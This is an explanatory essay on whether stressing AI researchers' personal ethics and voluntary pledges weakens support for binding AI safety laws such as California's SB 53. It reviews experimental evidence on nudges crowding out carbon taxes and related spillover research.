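# Does an emphasis on researchers' ethics crowd out AI safety policy?

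## What does it mean to say that researcher ethics crowds out policy?

Efforts to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe take two broad forms. Researcher ethics consists of the codes, oaths, pledges and personal standards that guide individual scientists and engineers. Structural AI safety policy consists of binding rules and public institutions that constrain all AI developers, whatever their intentions. Many people favour both, but some behavioural scientists have argued, mostly from cases such as climate change and plastic waste, that asking individuals to behave better can weaken support for changing the rules everyone works under. They call this crowding out. If it happens in AI too, emphasising researchers' ethics could delay laws that would constrain careless researchers.

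Unlike a statute that binds an engineer's employer, a pledge binds only the engineers who sign it. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, meaning systems that can pick out and kill a person without a human making the final decision. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted 2,400 individual signatories from 90 countries. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons, but no court enforces that promise.

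California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on AI companies regardless of how scrupulous their engineers are. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest AI models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted.

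Company promises fall somewhere between researcher ethics and policy. More than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, signed the weapons pledge alongside the individuals. For a company, signing was a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no law obliges it to make or keep. Employees may experience the promise as a rule because a manager can enforce it, but a legislature has to rely on the company's word.

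### Chater and Loewenstein's argument

The crowding-out argument comes mainly from Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School, and George Loewenstein, an economist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University. Both sat on the academic advisory board of the British government's "Nudge Unit". A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example by setting a new default, without forbidding any option or changing prices much. They came to doubt their own speciality, published the case against it in 2022 and answered their critics a year later.

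Chater and Loewenstein's *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023) gives their sharpest definition of individual-level and system-level measures. An individual-level measure (the "i-frame") tries to change what the players of a game do under its existing rules. A system-level measure (the "s-frame") changes the rules, for instance with a tax, a ban, a licence or a liability law. The same measure can be either, depending on which game is being considered. A ban on displaying cigarettes in shops merely nudges smokers, who can still buy them, but it changes the rules for shopkeepers. Players can be groups as well as people, so by this definition an AI company's safety promise is one player's move, however much it resembles a regulation, because it leaves the industry's rules unchanged.

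Their case starts from disappointing results. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, whose work they cite, analysed 126 trials by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, and found an average effect of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for nudges in academic journals. In Science Friday's radio interview *Fixing Society’s Toughest Problems?* (2026), Chater recalls that during his six years on the UK's Climate Change Committee, no idea about individual behaviour made a real difference. The nudges he might have proposed would have cut people's heating costs by 1% or 2%, while the big savings came from things like closing coal-fired power stations.

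A weak measure does little harm if it is cheap and everyone knows it is weak. But Chater and Loewenstein argue that working on individual behaviour changes how people diagnose the problem. Experts who study lapses of self-control come to see obesity as one, even though the food on sale has changed a great deal over 40 or 50 years and willpower can hardly have collapsed across the whole Western world in that time. The public tends to do the same, because it is easier to sympathise with a struggling person, or to blame one, than to think about a system. This work also takes up researchers' time, since a team that spends three years testing reminders can't spend those years designing a tax.

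Companies that oppose regulation have good reason to encourage this view. In the early 2000s the oil company BP ran a large advertising campaign around the personal "carbon footprint", the emissions caused by one person's way of life. Nearly 300,000 people completed its footprint calculator in 2004. Chater told Science Friday that the fossil fuel industry was meanwhile working to slow national and international agreements on switching to other fuels. In Bittel's interview *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*, Loewenstein credits BP with inventing the footprint. In their academic work, he and Chater claim only that BP promoted it, which is safer and is enough for the argument.

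Litter and recycling are the older example. In 1971 Keep America Beautiful, a group sponsored by packaging and drinks companies, first aired a television advertisement in which an actor in Native American costume sheds a tear over a polluted landscape. It ended with the lines "People start pollution. People can stop it." *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an excerpt from Chater and Loewenstein's 2026 book *It's on You*, describes how the same companies fought "bottle bills", laws that let customers reclaim a deposit when they return a container. The oil and plastics industries later promoted recycling as the answer to plastic waste, although Americans have recycled less than 10% of their plastic over 40 years. Cities got larger results by changing the rules. After San Jose, California, banned plastic bags, the number in its storm drains fell by 89%. By 2022, after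 industry lobbying, ten states had forbidden their cities to pass such bans.

The size of the campaigns' effect is harder to establish. Chater and Loewenstein treat the spending as indirect evidence that the tactic works, since companies would hardly have paid for the campaigns for decades if they expected nothing in return. But nobody can observe how many bottle bills the United States would have passed without the advertisement. Their claim is also narrower than the book's title suggests. They do not rank crowding out among the main causes of inaction on climate change or hold that it always occurs, and they accept that the two kinds of measure can reinforce each other. They worry about policy makers "overbuying" a modest measure in the hope of avoiding a difficult one. They do not think the companies are wicked. In their view, a firm that fends off regulation is usually acting within the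 rules, and that is why they want to change the rules.

*It's On You* adds little about technology. The subjects listed in Clegg's (2026) review of the book run from obesity and pensions to gun violence and road deaths, and the only digital one is privacy, which shares a chapter with several others. In the radio interview, Chater extends the argument to screen time and social media, where large technology companies benefit if consumers see the problem as their own. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, apply it to AI, but they too focus on users, whose case differs from that of the engineers who build the systems. People shame one another for relying on chatbots, and companies attach a line telling users to check the output. Drawing on studies of climate debate, Maitra and colleagues argue that this moral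 quarrel diverts public attention from product recalls and legislation.

### Targets and mechanisms

Crowding out occurs when an individual-level or voluntary measure reduces support for, attention to, or adoption of a system-level measure. Public support, officials' attention and the law can each change without the others. In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the statement of a campaign for binding limits on AI, 69% of respondents wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, and only 9% disagreed. Congress has passed no such ban. A committee may also shelve a bill because companies have promised to act, even if public support for the bill hasn't changed.

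The literature offers several mechanisms:

- People who believe that a cheap measure will solve a problem see less need for an expensive one. This false hope is the explanation that Loewenstein and his colleagues favour for their carbon tax experiments.
- Attention is limited, so a debate about personal conduct leaves less room for a debate about rules.
- Having done something about a threat, people feel that they have made progress and worry about it less, even if what they did hardly helped.
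- Moral licensing is the feeling of being free to do less after having done something good.
- Forestalling is deliberate: a company acts voluntarily in order to head off a law.

False hope and forestalling respond to different remedies. In the carbon tax experiments, the effect disappeared once participants learned how little the nudge would achieve, so being candid about a code's limits might correct false hope. It would do much less about forestalling, because the company, and perhaps the legislator, may already know how little the promise binds.

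### From consumers to researchers, and from opinion to law

Carrying the argument into AI takes two further steps, and either could fail.

Crowding out would work differently among researchers than among consumers. A householder who switches to green electricity is also a voter, so the same person can do the good deed and lose interest in the tax. With AI, an engineer signs the pledge and somebody else decides about the law. Moral licensing might make the engineer care less about regulation, but that is one person's support, and it matters mainly because legislators ask engineers for advice. For the public to care less about regulation, people would have to hear of the pledge and believe that it will work. Evidence about householders' own good deeds does not establish that onlookers respond this way.

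Researcher ethics may not be as weak as nudges. If someone with rare skills refuses to work on a project, that could set it back much more than one customer turning down a thermostat hurts an oil company. But the evidence on written codes is discouraging. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) cited experiments in which reading ethics guidelines had no significant influence on software developers' decisions, and argued that developers don't feel accountable when many people share responsibility. In the interviews for *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), many AI practitioners answered ethical questions by citing legal standards, company policy or business practice, and one software engineer placed all responsibility on the tool's users. Among practitioners like these, there may be too little emphasis on ethics to crowd anything out, and a new law would influence them through the kind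 of reasoning they already use.

Researchers can also use their standing to ask for laws, which consumers who recycle rarely do. Signatories of the 2018 weapons pledge called on governments to adopt "strong international norms, regulations and laws". In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The reason experts gave is that no company can credibly slow down alone, since less cautious rivals would gain ground (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, signed both documents. Some people evidently combine personal commitment with a demand for public action, though those who sign such statements may have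 wanted regulation all along.

A survey can show that support for a rule drops by several points, but whether the rule becomes law also depends on lobbying, the legislative calendar, a governor's signature and whether anybody knows what to write. AI differs from tobacco on the last point. Chater and Loewenstein distinguish a "good faith" account of lasting social problems, in which everyone wants a solution and nobody has found one, from a "conflictual" account, in which somebody profits from the problem and blocks the solution. They think the conflictual account is right in most of their cases, and they are persuasive about smoking, since taxes and bans were known remedies that the industry fought. The signatories of the 2026 statement describe something closer to the good-faith account when they write that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development.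 When the remedy is that uncertain, a law may be missing because nobody knows what it should say, as well as because researchers' ethics displaced it, and voluntary practice may be one way for legislators to learn what a law could require.

### What evidence would count

The rival view is that ethics and policy are complements, meaning that codes and promises either don't change the chance of laws being passed or increase it. If a study large enough to detect an effect found none, that would count against crowding out and fit the weaker version of the complement view. The stronger version would need evidence of a positive effect, and the evidence to look for depends on the target.

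| Target | Would support crowding out | Would support the stronger complement view |
|---|---|---|
| Public support | People who read about researchers' codes favour regulation less than people who do not | They favour it more |
| Officials' attention | Legislators cite codes or promises as a reason to wait | Legislators take codes as a first draft, or act because researchers asked them to |
| The law | Laws arrive later or weaker because promises came first | Laws arrive sooner or stronger because promises came first |

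The top row is the easiest to test, using a survey experiment in which randomly chosen groups see different information, so that researchers can attribute differences in their answers to it. Effects on the law itself are harder to test, mostly because it is difficult to establish what caused a law to take the form it did. In the opening findings of SB 53, the California legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but it makes reporting mandatory because "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It looks as if the voluntary promises complemented the law by helping to prepare for it. Yet the statute also lets each company write its own framework. Without the voluntary frameworks, legislators might have imposed a common standard, acted sooner, or lacked a model to work from and done nothing. The order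 of events is consistent with all of these possibilities. To choose among them, researchers would need to compare a similar industry or jurisdiction where no promises came first, or ask the people who drafted the bill what they would otherwise have written.

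## Does offering a nudge lower support for a tax?

The most direct evidence for crowding out comes from experiments on climate policy. In 2017 and 2018, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked about 4,400 people whether they would introduce a tax, usually a carbon tax. They varied whether a nudge was also available or had come up first. In all six experiments, fewer people chose the tax when they had a nudge aimed at the same problem. The drop ranged from 8 to 19 percentage points, and some of the smaller drops could have been due to chance.

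### A carbon tax beside a green default

Participants in the first experiment, Study 1A, earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They all read about a nudge that would sign households up to a renewable electricity plan by default, leaving them free to switch, and a tax of $40 per ton of carbon on companies and individuals. They rated how effective and how painful each policy would be, then imagined themselves as policymakers. Some could introduce the tax or do nothing, while others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Since everybody had read about the nudge, the groups differed only in whether they could introduce it.

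Of the 101 people who could choose only the tax, 70% chose it. Of the 100 who could also choose the nudge, 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 29 percentage points.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with 800 people, as Study 1B, the effect was weaker. Half of the participants saw the same descriptions as before, and their support for the tax fell from 72% without the nudge to 63% with it. If the nudge made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), which is above the usual 5% cut-off. The other half read that the tax would substantially raise the price of transport, heating and electricity, and their support fell from 46% to 38% (p = 0.114). When the researchers analysed all 800 people together,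 they did detect an effect of the nudge. But the reminder about prices lowered support by 26 points, about three times as much as the nudge did, so talking about a carbon tax's cost would be a more effective way to defeat it than promoting a nudge.

People might dislike approving two policies at once, whatever the policies are. Study 2 tested this with 802 people. Half read about the green default, and half read about an unrelated nudge that would enrol employees in a workplace pension. Everyone read the description of the carbon tax that stressed its cost. As before, some participants could choose only the tax, and others could also choose the nudge they had read about.

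Among people who had read about the green default, 45% supported the tax when it was the only option and 26% when the nudge was available too. Among people who had read about the pension nudge, support was 44% either way. Subtracting the change in the pension group from the change in the green group gives the effect that is specific to the topic:

(45.05 − 26.00) − (43.72 − 44.28) = 19.05 + 0.56 ≈ 19.6 points

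If people merely disliked approving two policies, the pension nudge would also have lowered support for the tax. Study 2 gives the clearest result of the series, though its 20-point drop probably overstates the usual effect. The green half of the study nearly repeated the half of Study 1B that stressed the tax's cost, with about 400 people each time, and in Study 1B the nudge lowered support for the tax by only 8 points.

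If opinion about AI works the same way, a code of conduct could lower support only for laws on the problem it addresses. The pledge against autonomous weapons might weaken support for a weapons treaty, but it should not affect support for rules on reporting AI incidents.

### The order of the questions

In Study 3A, the researchers varied when the 1,208 participants read about the green default. Support for the carbon tax was 61% among those who decided on the tax before reading about the default, 43% among those who decided on the default first, and 45% among those who read about both policies before deciding on either. The researchers ran the same test on retirement saving, where the nudge was a default contribution of 8% of pay and the "tax" was an expansion of Social Security, the US public pension, with higher contributions and benefits. Support for the expansion was also 18 points lower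 when the nudge came first.

Considering the tax first made no difference to support for the nudge, a green default, which averaged 86% either way. If people felt that approving any one policy was enough, those who had just decided on a tax should have supported the nudge less. But the nudge placed almost no burden on them, so they had little reason to give it up. People seem to drop a painful measure when they have a painless one, but not the reverse.

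In Study 3A, support for the tax fell when participants considered the nudge first. California followed the same order, with companies' voluntary safety frameworks coming before SB 53, but the law still passed. Participants in the experiment went from the nudge to the tax within minutes, whereas a legislature that takes up a bill years after companies made their promises has had time to see how the companies behaved.

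Considering a nudge first lowered support for a carbon tax even among people trained in public policy. For Study 3B, the researchers emailed all 4,455 alumni of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school whose addresses they had, and 641 completed the survey. Most held a master's degree, and 54% had worked in roles involving public policy. The carbon tax was supported by 76% of those who considered it first, compared with 59% of those who considered the green default first. The drop for the Social Security tax was 10 points, just short of statistical significance. Among alumni with policy experience, the effect was significant for both taxes.

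Despite their expertise, the alumni on average rated each nudge as slightly more effective than the corresponding tax. However, only one in seven answered the email about "behavioral economics and public policy", and 41% of those who did had taken a graduate course in behavioural economics, so they may have been unusually favourable to nudges. They were also answering a survey and did not have to satisfy constituents or party leaders.

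| Experiment | People compared | Tax | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | Carbon | 70% | 55% | 0.025 |
| 1B, cost not stressed | 401 | Carbon | 72% | 63% | 0.069 |
| 1B, cost stressed | 399 | Carbon | 46% | 38% | 0.114 |
| 2, green nudge | 402 | Carbon | 45% | 26% | <0.001 |
| 2, pension nudge | 400 | Carbon | 44% | 44% | 0.910 |
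| 3A | 409 | Carbon | 61% | 43% | <0.001 |
| 3A | 401 | Social Security | 59% | 41% | <0.001 |
| 3B, policy alumni | 321 | Carbon | 76% | 59% | 0.001 |
| 3B, policy alumni | 320 | Social Security | 64% | 54% | 0.068 |
| 4 | 379 | Carbon | 70% | 60% | 0.064 |

When the researchers pooled the climate results, they found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.37. In a fairly evenly split yes-or-no vote, that is about 15 percentage points. The results varied more between experiments than chance would predict.

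### False hope and its correction

Crowding out can occur even when people reason well. Suppose a voter thinks that a carbon tax would cost her 5 and bring benefits worth 8. With no alternative, she votes for it. Then she hears of a green default and mistakenly believes that it would deliver 6 of those 8 for nothing. The tax would now add only 2 for a cost of 5, so she votes against it. If she later learns that the default would deliver only 1, the tax would add 7, and she supports it again.

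Participants did overrate the nudge. In Study 1A they thought the two policies about equally effective, and in several later experiments they rated the nudge higher, although a carbon tax would cut emissions far more. Even people who knew the tax was more effective became less willing to introduce it when they could have the nudge, which fits the example, since 8 is more than 6. But if voters were simply doing this sum, the effect should have been larger among people who thought the nudge was the better policy, and it was not consistently larger. Loewenstein's team suspect motivated reasoning, in which people who would rather not pay a tax have a reason to believe in a painless substitute and can keep believing in it as long as nobody corrects them.

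Study 4 added a warning that the nudge would do little. The researchers analysed the answers of 757 people who had passed an attention check. The tax was supported by 70% of people who considered it first and 60% of those who considered the nudge first. Another group also considered the nudge first, but read that green defaults move only a fraction of the population, that household electricity accounts for a small part of carbon emissions, and that the policy would therefore do very little. In that group, 72% supported the tax. The warning did not detectably lower support for the nudge, which was 79% with the warning and 82% without it.

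Another group learned instead that the revenue from a carbon tax could pay for cuts in other taxes, as it partly does in British Columbia. Support for the tax in this group was 73%. This is weaker evidence about crowding out, because the researchers did not give the same information to anyone who considered the tax first, and the information may just have made the tax more attractive. The effect of the warning about the nudge is easier to interpret because the warning did not mention the tax. But the drop in support that it reversed was uncertain in this experiment (p = 0.064). The difference between people who read the warning and people who considered the nudge without it was more certain (p = 0.024).

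Candour about an AI code might protect support for a law in the same way, provided that the information is about the code's limits. Americans tend to overestimate the climate benefit of recycling and changing light bulbs, and to underestimate that of skipping a long flight. Teaching them which actions work best might correct this, but *Why common climate messaging often backfires*, from the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability, reports research suggesting that lessons focused too narrowly on individual actions may reduce support for collective ones. Telling engineers how to be more ethical could have the same drawback, even if the advice is accurate.

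### What comes to mind

In the carbon tax experiments, researchers asked people to decide on a tax they were shown, but in politics somebody has to think of the tax first. *Costly Distractions*, a 2023 preprint by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, including Chater and Loewenstein, examines whether hearing about individual-level measures changes which policies people come up with themselves. The researchers attribute the reduction in systemic thinking to limited attention and call it an "attentional opportunity cost".

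They ran two experiments with 1,800 people in total, covering climate change, retirement saving and public health, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants learned about measures aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others about system-level measures, such as taxes and mandates. In the first experiment, those who had learned about individual measures were more likely to propose individual measures of their own, and more likely to hold individuals, rather than organisations, responsible for solving the problem. In the second, they were more likely to donate to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform. The donations are valuable evidence because the carbon tax experiments recorded only what people said they would do.

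The comparison is harder to interpret than those in the carbon tax experiments. Crowding out means that learning about awareness campaigns turns people away from taxes. But the same gap would appear if learning about awareness campaigns had no effect and learning about taxes made people think of taxes. Telling these explanations apart requires a group that learned about neither kind of policy. Participants may also have taken the policies they had just read about as examples of what the researchers wanted.

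The project has apparently grown since. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025), which did not find crowding out in its own experiments, describes the earlier project as five experiments. It reports that participants in that project who saw individual measures also rated system-level ones as less effective. The project does not seem to have appeared in a journal. The lead author's profile at his university in Hong Kong, HKUST IEMS's *David Hagmann*, lists the paper without one.

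If the effect is real, it could matter before there is any bill to support or oppose. In *Judgment and Decision Making in Organizations*, a student summary of the project, Liao suggests that attention to individual measures may push systemic ones off the policy agenda. A poll about an existing AI bill would not detect this, because asking about the bill would remind people that a law was possible. An open question about what should be done would be a better test.

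### People who have already done their part

Governments use nudges to influence other people, whereas researcher ethics is closer to a good deed of one's own. An earlier experiment in Japan looked at good deeds of this kind. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan shut down most of its reactors, and a campaign called *setsuden* ("power saving") urged households to turn down the air conditioning, unplug appliances and switch off lights. About four years later, Seth Werfel, a political scientist at Stanford, surveyed 12,000 people there. Half of them read about the campaign and ticked off the things they had done to save energy. The rest either read about the campaign without getting a checklist or read nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

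*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (Werfel, 2017) found that people who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Everyone in the experiment had already lived through the campaign, so Werfel varied whether they had just listed their efforts, not how much energy they had saved. The experiment therefore shows the effect of thinking about one's good deeds, but not whether doing more of them leads people to oppose taxes. The effect was larger among people who had done more, but they may have differed from the others in many ways.

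Werfel's explanation is that the checklist made people feel that enough was already being done. Those who completed it rated individual action as more important relative to government action, and ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities. Follow-up surveys fit this explanation fairly well. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota 2017) reports that a list with a single easy action made no significant difference, presumably because people don't think one such action is enough. But people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, which is harder to explain this way because stating an opinion is hardly progress. Werfel also tested for moral licensing by making people feel good about themselves, but the result was inconclusive.

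A different team found a similar effect in New Zealand. They surveyed 1,846 owners of "lifestyle blocks" (small rural properties) and gave some of them information about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that this information lowered support for climate policy in agriculture, and that it was more likely to lower support for climate policy than for biodiversity policy. This difference agrees with Study 2, in which a pension nudge did not change support for a carbon tax.

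Of these experiments, Werfel's comes closest to the situation of an engineer who has just signed a pledge or completed an ethics review. It suggests that such an engineer might care a little less about regulation for a while. But Werfel told Kubota that it would be "way too strong" to apply his findings to people who devote their lives to the environment and campaign for government action. Many of the AI researchers who sign public statements are more like those campaigners than like a householder with a checklist, because they are often asking for laws when they sign.

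### From survey answers to laws

Participants in these experiments were not deciding on a real carbon tax, so their choices did not affect emissions or what they paid. Most of the evidence comes from online volunteers, whose views may differ from those of voters at large. Loewenstein and his colleagues admit that the lawmaking process might limit the effect, but they still expect some effect because officials respond to public opinion.

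The researchers also measured most people's attitudes only once, shortly after they had read about a nudge or listed their good deeds. Werfel did question about 200 people a second time, but he wanted to see how the checklist would change their answers, not whether the change lasted. If the effect fades overnight, it would hardly matter to a bill that takes two years to pass.

In a real campaign, supporters of the tax would also tell people that the nudge would achieve little. In most of the carbon tax experiments, nobody told participants this. Study 4 suggests that supporters would win back much of the lost support if people heard and believed them. But an industry with a larger advertising budget might drown them out. Supporters of bottle bills, for example, faced opposition from the companies behind Keep America Beautiful.

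## Why do other studies find no crowding out?

Several teams have looked for crowding out and found little or none. Few of them directly contradict the carbon tax experiments, because most asked a different question. In those experiments, Loewenstein's team asked people to decide on a tax and a nudge. The other teams mostly had people read about individual measures, or think about their own good deeds, and then asked for their views on system-level measures.

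### Reading about climate measures in Iran and Australia

The closest thing to a direct challenge comes from two experiments that Ghasemi and colleagues published in October 2025, following up the research on attention by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues. The first involved 303 people in Iran, recruited through social media, and 308 students in Sydney. Everyone rated the effectiveness of ten climate measures. One group saw eight individual measures, such as lifestyle changes, and two systemic ones, such as government regulations. A second group saw eight systemic measures and two individual ones, and a third saw five of each. Participants then said how strongly they supported national policies such as carbon taxes and public transport investment, how much society needed to change, and how far the problem was the government's responsibility.

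In the second experiment, the researchers surveyed 624 members of the Australian public and contrasted individual and systemic measures more sharply. Each participant rated eight individual measures, rated eight systemic ones, or took a science quiz. The quiz group read about neither kind of measure, so comparing it with the other two groups could show which kind caused any difference between them. All the measures concerned energy, because the researchers expected crowding out to be most likely when an individual measure and a systemic one address the same issue.

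The mix of measures had no statistically significant effect on any answer in any sample. In the second experiment, its effects on support for energy policies and for other climate policies were far from significant (p > 0.39 for both). Inattention is unlikely to explain this, at least in the first experiment, where participants could tell which kind of measure they had mostly seen.

A study can also miss a real effect because it is too small. With three equal groups, an experiment on 300 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two of them. An experiment on 624 people has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27. The average effect in the carbon tax experiments was 0.30, so the second experiment would probably have detected an effect of that size, but each half of the first would have had about a 40% chance of missing it. If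 the true effect were only 0.12, even the second experiment would have had only about a 25% chance of detecting it.

The reported effect sizes leave similar room for doubt. Which group people were in explained less than 1.8% of the variation in any answer. Even that small a share could reflect a gap of nearly a third of a standard deviation between the highest and lowest groups, if the three groups' average answers were evenly spaced. The experiments are decent evidence that reading about individual measures does not do much damage, but only weak evidence that it does none.

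The Iranians and the students thought that systemic measures worked better than individual ones, so they had little reason to accept individual measures as a substitute. But the Australian public rated the two kinds almost equally effective, at 3.06 and 3.00 out of 5. If false hope were enough to cause crowding out, this group should have shown crowding out, but it didn't.

One finding is consistent with crowding out. Australians in the second experiment who said they mostly came across individual measures in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy (a standardised coefficient of −0.13). But they were also less inclined to believe that individual measures could replace systemic ones, whereas false hope would have made them more inclined to believe it. Participants also reported their own exposure, and those who dislike climate policy may follow different media.

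### Values, and who pays

Werfel's experiment in Japan suggested that listing one's own efforts to save energy reduces support for a carbon tax. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) tried a similar checklist on American volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Psychologists use "spillover" to mean the effect of one environmentally friendly action on other actions or on support for policy. It can be positive or negative, and negative spillover onto policy support is a form of crowding out.

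The first study had 3,182 participants after exclusions. One group ticked which of 13 habits they had, such as turning off fans when leaving a room. A second group did the same and then wrote a sentence or two about how these habits related to their values. A third group did neither. Everyone then read about a carbon tax of $50 per ton in their own state. Half read that it would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, and half read that polluting industries would have to pay.

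Support fell only among people who had just ticked the list and read that individuals would pay the tax. They were also more likely to say that they already did a lot, so the tax was unfair. Writing about their values removed most of the drop in support but did not produce an increase. About a third of those who wrote about their values had mentioned money, and wanting to save money is a reason to oppose a tax. For the second study, with 1,599 people, the researchers therefore asked about motives other than saving money, and added questions about identity and how people in society should behave. The revised writing task increased support.

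| Study | What people did first | Who would pay | Change in support, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticked the list | Individuals | −0.16 | 0.005 |
| 1 | Ticked the list and wrote about values | Individuals | −0.06 | 0.273 |
| 1 | Ticked the list | Industry | −0.04 | 0.569 |
| 2 | Ticked the list | Individuals | −0.09 | 0.145 |
| 2 | Ticked the list and wrote about values, identity and society | Individuals | +0.17 | 0.006 |

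In the second study, 57% of people who did the longer exercise supported the tax, compared with just under 50% of people who did no exercise and 45% of those who only ticked the list. That difference is large enough to decide a referendum. But the researchers got it by steering people away from thrift, and a public campaign has much less control over what people think about.

When Sparkman and colleagues pooled their two studies, the checklist alone lowered support by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). So they did find crowding out, but less than half as much as in the carbon tax experiments. Who would pay the tax mattered far more, since support among people who were not given an exercise was almost a full standard deviation higher when the tax fell on industry.

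Karine Lacroix and her colleagues found a similar pattern in three surveys of almost 6,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*. Reminding people of what they had done for the climate made them feel more strongly that they had done enough, as Werfel would have predicted, but also that they were environmentalists. Their willingness to take collective action did not fall. Support for a carbon tax on companies rose, while support for one on individuals stayed the same. A null result may therefore come from two real effects that cancel out.

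Laws such as SB 53 put their costs on companies, so someone who reads that AI engineers have signed a code would not expect to pay for the law. That reader has not done a good deed either, so neither condition for the drop that Sparkman and colleagues found applies. Both could apply to the engineers, who did sign the code and might face more paperwork or a slower project under a new law.

### New habits and later opinions

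A checklist only reminds people of old habits. To test the effect of a new one, *Can't Hurt, Might Help* (Lacasse, 2017) recruited 125 people through community organisations and asked a random subset to adopt an environmentally friendly habit for three weeks. Those people became more likely to contact their senator about climate change, but their support for policies to reduce emissions hardly changed. Contacting a senator takes some effort, so this is stronger evidence than a survey answer, but such a small study can only roughly estimate the effect.

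*Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* (2024) describes a larger obstacle to drawing conclusions from everyday patterns of behaviour. Its experiment used a task that required real effort. People who did one thing for the environment also tended to do another, but completing the task made them neither more nor less likely to sign an environmental petition. The obvious explanation is that some people care more about the environment and so do more for it. Sharpe, Perlaviciute and Steg (2021) found support for this. Once they accounted for people's motivation, the link between green behaviour and support for environmental policy weakened or vanished.

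The same pattern holds over several years. *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either* (Lyne, 2026) describes a study by Omid Ghasemi and others that followed almost 2,800 Australians from 2021 to 2024. People who did more in their private lives, such as recycling or cycling to work, were also more likely to sign petitions, attend demonstrations and support climate policies. But when someone started doing more privately, they were no more or less politically engaged the following year. Private habits stayed fairly constant over the period, while support for climate policy declined slightly, which Ghasemi suggests may be due to the rising cost of living.

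This study helps answer whether crowding out lasts, which the earlier experiments left open. If good deeds steadily reduced people's interest in policy, four years of data on the same people should have shown it. But a yearly survey would miss an effect that fades within a few weeks. The study also examined people's own behaviour, not what happens when a government or company offers a cheap measure in place of a costly one. Ghasemi told Lyne that the results are no reason to dismiss the concern about institutions shifting their responsibilities onto consumers.

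The results count against the view that emphasising researchers' ethics increases support for AI safety policy as much as against the view that it reduces support. If AI engineers who follow a strict personal code also favour regulation, the code may not be the reason.

Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment behind the warning that lessons about individual actions can weaken support for collective ones, reported in *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*. They randomly divided 3,895 Americans into groups and taught some of them which lifestyle changes reduce emissions most. According to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability, those people became more committed to effective changes, such as eating poultry and other lower-carbon meats. But when the lesson covered only personal behaviour, they also became less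 committed to voting or demonstrating for the climate.

Goldwert and colleagues found a drop in commitment to collective action, while Ghasemi and colleagues found no drop in support for policy. People may still favour a law while becoming less willing to help pass it, which would explain both results. Willingness to act may matter more than opinion for AI researchers, who are too few to swing an election. A training course that made them more careful at work but less willing to testify could do harm without changing their answers in an opinion poll.

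### Averages across many studies

Across studies of spillover, the average effect on behaviour and policy support is close to zero. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 effects from 22 studies in which an intervention changed one environmentally friendly behaviour and researchers measured other behaviours, intentions or policy support. The first change slightly increased people's intentions to do other things for the environment, by 0.17 standard deviations. The estimate was −0.03 for what they actually did and −0.01 for policy support.

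That estimate seems to rest on few results. Geiger, Brick and colleagues updated the analysis in *More green than gray?* (2021). They counted 60 effects on intentions and behaviour in the earlier analysis, which would leave about 17 for policy support. Their update covered 38 studies and more than 26,000 people but left out policy support. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no spillover onto behaviour as if there was some, but only about twice as likely for intentions.

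Geiger and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results. Almost two-thirds of the effects they collected were not statistically significant, and in a biased literature many of those would have stayed unpublished. But if the true effect on intentions was as large as they estimated, the typical study had only a 13% chance of detecting it. A single small study that finds no spillover is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

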